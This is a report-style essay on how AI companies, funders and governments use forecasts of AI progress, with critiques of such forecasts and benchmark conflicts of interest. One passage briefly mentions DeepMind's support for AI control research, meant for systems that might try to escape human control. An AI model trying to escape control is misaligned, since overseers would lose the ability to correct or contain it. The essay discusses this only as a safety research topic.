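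OpenAI also reported that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every day that a person works. eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Even if an agent's day of work were worth as much as a researcher's, total labour would rise only 4.1-fold. In Cotra's simple model, that would roughly double the rate of discovery. The real effect is probably smaller, because people still choose the problems and check the results.

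Unlike an outsider, a company can help make a forecast about its own work come true. If progress is slow, OpenAI can move more staff and computing power to the project. The 2028 date is therefore useful for understanding what the company is trying to do, but independent measurements are a better guide to whether it will succeed.

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to planning for a range of dates. In April 2025 its researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which bases its research choices on assumptions about AI progress. They were very uncertain when powerful AI would arrive, but thought it plausible that developers would build it by 2030. They therefore preferred safety measures that the company could put in place quickly if it had to, because a method that needs many more years of basic research might not be ready in time.

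They also assumed that AI's abilities would not jump suddenly without a comparable increase in computing power or research effort. If that's right, researchers can test a safety method on today's models, find out where it fails, and improve it before they need it for more dangerous ones. If abilities could jump suddenly, a method might work on every model the company had tested and fail on the next.

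Abilities that rise smoothly with research effort could still rise very fast in calendar time if AI did most of the research, so the assumption doesn't guarantee that people will have much time. DeepMind's researchers recognise this and conclude that AI would then have to help with safety research too. O'Brien and colleagues mention that DeepMind has also endorsed work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape human control. This work suits a plan for advanced AI arriving early because it doesn't require researchers to first solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. DeepMind's paper shows which research its researchers preferred, but it contains no budget, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on that research.

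Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has used forecasts to decide whether AI deserves its attention. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. He argued that this chance was high enough to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and the foundation increased its work on them that year.

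The foundation did its most detailed research on the date afterwards. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the world, partly by comparison with the human brain. She also estimated when someone would be able to afford that much computing power. Her median date was around 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35%.

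Both estimates are above 10%, so neither would have reversed the 2016 decision. A change of that size could still make slow projects, such as funding doctorates, less attractive to a foundation. But Cotra's forecasts don't show which grants the foundation would make under one date and refuse under another, so an outsider can't tell how much money the foundation redirected because of her work.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced in spring 2025 that it would put most of its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, partly because it thought this could plausibly happen by 2030. It kept its existing articles on other problems, such as pandemics and factory farming, but planned to produce less new material about them.

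The charity's decision depends partly on when AI transforms the world, because its advice takes years to have an effect. A student who reads an article in 2025 might need two years to finish a degree and another two to become useful in a job. If AI transforms the world in 2030, she has perhaps one year to help. If it happens in 2045, the charity could still persuade many more people after 2030, and would lose less by waiting. To justify the change, the charity needed more than the forecast. It also had to believe that its readers could make the transition go better, and that they would do more good that way than by working on pandemics.

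### Waiting for a measured ability

AI companies can apply their safety frameworks without agreeing on when dangerous abilities will arrive. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Each document describes abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. Each company tests its models for these abilities and strengthens its safeguards when it finds them.

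In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with dangerous weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The company made the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) harder to steal, and added filters to block help with such weapons. The Government Office for Science cites Anthropic's announcement as evidence that AI crossed critical thresholds in 2025. This is one of the clearest cases of a test result determining when a company changed its conduct. The same result would have triggered the same change in 2023 or 2030.

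A company using a framework like this still needs a short-term forecast to decide how often to test. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic improvement, and at least every three months. A later version allowed up to six months' worth of improvements between full assessments. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The safeguards for the next level must also be nearly ready when a test shows that the company needs them, and some take more than a few months to build.

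Companies write these rules themselves and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion as a category. Anyone forecasting when a company will act therefore has to predict its choices as well as its technology.

### How the four routes compare

Each route would give the funder in the earlier example a different way to decide. Her quick project is worth 6 units no matter when the critical capability arrives, and her slow programme is worth 10, but only if the capability arrives after five years.

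If she asks experts to rank the two projects, their answer may depend on the period in her question, even if their beliefs about AI are the same. A question about progress within two years, as in the research-priorities survey, would favour the quick project. A question about what governments could achieve in 10 to 20 years, as in the OECD's survey, would favour the slow programme.

If she uses the British scenarios and the critical capability is AI that matches most people at most mental tasks, the slow programme fails in three of the five scenarios. This is a good reason to look for a way to protect it, but it doesn't mean that the programme has a 60% chance of failing. With another slow-progress scenario in the set, it would have failed in three of six.

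If she plans for a fixed date of 2029, she can put all her money into the quick project and start at once, but she gives up 4 units if the capability arrives late. If she plans for 2040 instead and the capability arrives early, she loses all 6 units that the quick project would have produced.

If a funder starts the slow programme but waits to move her money until a test shows that a model has a particular ability, the result depends on how much warning the test gives. A few months may be enough for a company that controls a model's release to add a filter, but a government that needs new specialists has to start years before the test result.

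| Route | What most affects the result | What organisations did in the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by experts | The budget and period in the question | Published priorities, built scenarios |
| Testing against scenarios | Which futures the set includes | Examined existing strategies |
| Planning around a date or trend | Whether the date or trend is right | Set research goals, changed what they published, paid for computers |
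| Waiting for a measured ability | How much warning the test gives | Strengthened a model's safeguards |

The last two routes have the clearest effects, but their methods may have little to do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and 80,000 Hours were deciding about their own work, whereas the OECD and the Government Office for Science advise others, who may take years to respond and rarely record which document persuaded them. An organisation may also announce a date to justify a decision it has already made. To show whether a forecast influenced its decision, it would have to write down, before seeing the forecast, what it plans to fund and which answer would change that plan.

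## What are the objections to setting priorities by forecast?

Some critics think forecasts of AI should have much less influence on what governments and funders do. Most of their objections apply only to certain forecasts or certain ways of using them, but two apply to forecasting in general. People may change what happens by acting on a forecast, and they can't learn from any forecast what they ought to want.

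### Unreliable numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), has roughly this argument:

1. A government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
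2. To justify a restriction with a probability, it needs similar past events, a reliable model or a forecaster with a relevant record.
3. For extinction caused by AI, it has none of these.
4. It therefore shouldn't restrict AI development because of such a probability.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and some physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. After participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had spent months trying to persuade each other, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

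Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show who is right about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the noise would cancel out and about 80,000 would be enough. Far fewer are needed to catch someone who gives a 1% chance to events that are really one in a million. Over 300 independent events, she should expect three to happen, and if she were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the third step still seems right.

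The argument is much weaker against five-year forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also don't mind companies using extinction forecasts for their own decisions. But they want policymakers to ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. This criticism is serious for ESPAI and less so for LEAP, whose panellists explain their forecasts.

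They want governments to invest in resilience (society's ability to limit harm and recover from it) instead of acting on probabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the same two researchers, lists measures that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

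The best reply is that planners who refuse to state a forecast still act on an unstated one. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) points out that leaders who make a foreign policy decision are predicting that its benefits will outweigh its costs. Suppose a licensing rule would cost 10 units and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000. The rule is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, but nobody can challenge its estimate if it doesn't state one.

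Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a forecast. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open AI models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That is sensible only if such an AI is unlikely, or at least not imminent. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping society's options open, relies on a forecast more explicitly. It assumes that there is a real possibility AI will transform the world within ten years, and that governments need years to build the capacity to deal with it.

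They could fairly answer that a government needs a better justification for imposing a licence than for leaving people alone. This is a view about what governments should be allowed to do, so no forecast could refute it. But officials also have to divide money between measures that restrict nobody, such as retraining workers and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, and their choice will depend on what they expect to happen.

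As a compromise, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests reporting the evidence for and against an event separately. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of a star looks like one in three. But you can be sure of only one star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between the two measures how much you don't know.

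Two experts who both give a disaster a 25% chance may therefore mean very different things. One might have strong evidence, and be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. More research would be much more useful in the second case. But Lohn's method won't always settle a decision. The funder in the earlier example should switch projects at a probability of 40%, but the second expert's range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, so she can't tell from it whether to switch.

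### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year. He later changed this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US chip industry came to use this observation, known as Moore's law, as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Equipment makers could prepare for the chips due in four years because they knew that chipmakers were planning for them too, and a chipmaker that planned for slower progress could expect to fall behind.

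The sociology of expectations studies how visions like this attract money and allies before there is a product to sell. A laboratory might promise a breakthrough within ten years to win a grant. If the funder then makes the breakthrough a goal of its programme, other laboratories have to promise it too. Universities train people for the new field, who then need it to succeed.

Investors may hear about AI's promise without hearing researchers' doubts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite earlier research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. They think their own survey of AI researchers supports this. But they compared researchers with the UK public, who were much less hopeful about AI's benefits, and didn't survey the investors and managers in between.

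There is less evidence that forecasts have caused investment in AI. Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, but they don't measure the effect. The British government did promise £1 billion for computing power after its AI plan forecast rapid growth, and OpenAI set itself dates for automating research. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

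All of these have other explanations. Better AI models could lead people to both forecast more progress and invest more, and someone enthusiastic about AI may both want it soon and think it inevitable. A better test would be whether investment rises after a widely read forecast that didn't coincide with any new technical result.

Belief and money also aren't always enough. Lyft's co-founder expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by 2021, and they didn't.

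A forecast can still be accurate when publishing it changes the chance of the event. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one encourages investors, which adds half of the published figure to that chance. If a forecaster publishes 15%, the chance rises to 22.5%, so her forecast is too low. If she publishes 30%, the chance rises to 30%, so her forecast is accurate. A warning can instead lower the chance of an event. If an accident has a 30% chance without a warning, and publishing one subtracts half of the published figure, the accurate forecast is 20%.

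Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. If a forecaster publishes a 30% chance and people's reactions raise the actual chance from 15% to 30%, her forecast is accurate, but publishing it has doubled the chance of the event. This might be good if the forecast helped safety researchers and power companies plan for the same date, and bad if it pushed AI companies into a race. The objection applies to any forecast that people act on. It's a reason for publishers to consider how readers will respond, but if forecasts were kept secret, only insiders could prepare.

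### Forecasters who gain from the forecast

The people who know most about unreleased AI models usually work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Alarming forecasts may get campaigners more attention than dull ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that worrying about AI may make someone more likely to take up forecasting. If readers can't tell how much these motives affected a forecast, they have reason to trust it less.

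A company can also influence forecasts through the tests that forecasters rely on. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a math benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but this became public only when the company announced its o3 model's record score that December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay private, according to a critical post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

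Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) confirmed that OpenAI owned 300 of the benchmark's problems and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. It had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, though it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors and promised to disclose such arrangements in future.

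None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But forecasters in the AI Digest's survey used the company's announced score as a starting point, and o3 later scored lower in Epoch AI's own tests. Sarma and colleagues mention a clearer attempt to look good on a test. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 model for conversational style and entered it in a public ranking, but that version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

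Epoch AI now lists its large donors. According to Epoch AI's *Support Us*, Coefficient Giving has given it nearly $48 million since June 2022, almost half of it in October 2026. This money makes Epoch AI less dependent on AI companies, but some readers will worry about Coefficient Giving's influence instead, because Coefficient Giving has treated advanced AI as a major risk since 2016.

Errors in a benchmark can also mislead forecasters, even when no one has a conflict of interest. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. Some of the rise in the best score during 2026 therefore probably came from the corrections rather than from improvements in AI.

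A forecast is less informative when the forecaster benefits from making it, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects a chief executive to predict it 90% of the time if it's coming and 80% of the time if it isn't, because investors like to hear it. The chief executive's prediction should raise her estimate only to 33%. If an independent expert would predict it 90% of the time when it's coming but only 30% of the time when it isn't, the expert's prediction should raise her estimate to 56%. The planner can still learn from the chief executive, especially when his prediction goes against his interests. If he predicts slow progress, her estimate should fall to 18%.

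Organisers can do a lot about this problem by recruiting people with different interests, disclosing who pays, and having someone with no stake in the answer settle the questions.

### What will happen and what should happen

Some critics worry that asking experts what AI will do distracts people from asking what it should do. How AI develops depends partly on what companies and governments choose, but a question like "When will AI replace lawyers?" makes it sound as if nobody controls it. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* criticises accounts in which technology arrives without anyone planning for it and takes society by surprise. Even if AI researchers are good at predicting the technology, they have no special authority to decide which future is best.

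O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys like ESPAI treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They designed their own survey partly for these reasons. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had recently published AI papers, and asked about their hopes, worries and priorities. They analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, about half of ESPAI's in 2023, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

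Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the UK public. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Two-thirds of the researchers said that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any public text or images, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

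The survey also included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets.

The 3% depends on how the answers were sorted. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" were counted separately, and including all of them would raise the figure to as much as 12%. The 3% is also compatible with ESPAI, whose median respondent gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, because someone can believe that and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

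O'Donovan and colleagues did ask for a prediction. When asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. The survey gave no date or definition, so nobody could prove the 51% wrong. People also need predictions to act on their values. The respondents strongly favoured government funding for AI in healthcare, but a minister who agrees with them still has to judge which systems will work by the time hospitals can install them.

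A forecast can't show which of two futures is better, but researchers can easily survey people about both how likely and how desirable a future is. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable possible developments in AI were. Each person rated 15 of 71 developments. Experts thought the developments more likely and less risky than the public did. They also gave risks less weight relative to benefits, so a government that asked only experts what to aim for would probably get different priorities from one that also asked the public.

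### Forecasts that nobody uses

Even good forecasts may make no difference. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff could bet points on world events. In total, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Samotin and colleagues report that analysts cited the market and a related forecasting project in only about two finished intelligence reports a year.

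To find out why, they interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects. Fifteen pointed to bureaucracy. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts used, and analysts had little to gain from them and risked creating a record of their mistakes. Fourteen said that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and twelve said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said that the tools were hard to use. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening.

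The interviewees may not be typical, because the researchers mostly approached people who already had links to forecasting. Officials may also have had reason to doubt the market's accuracy. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputes a study that found the market more accurate than intelligence reports. In that study, five analysts gave their own forecasts before estimating the probabilities that the reports implied for the same questions, so their forecasts could have influenced how they read the reports.

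Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would change the outcome. The interviews partly support this, but they also suggest that forecasts conditional on a decision wouldn't be enough, because an analyst who risks embarrassment by citing a forecast will avoid it, however useful it is.

Fifteen of the interviewees would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Many said that forecasting needed a senior official who would ask for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests giving policymakers a simple way to request forecasts, then reviewing how the answers affected their decisions. CNAS (2017), an American think tank that studied forecasting tournaments at a State Department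 bureau, recommends building predictions into a decision-making framework. These recommendations are plausible but untested.

These objections concern how governments use forecasts, and a similar objection applies to resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build it. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Officials who give up on forecasts because their colleagues ignore them may therefore find that those colleagues also ignore proposals for resilience.
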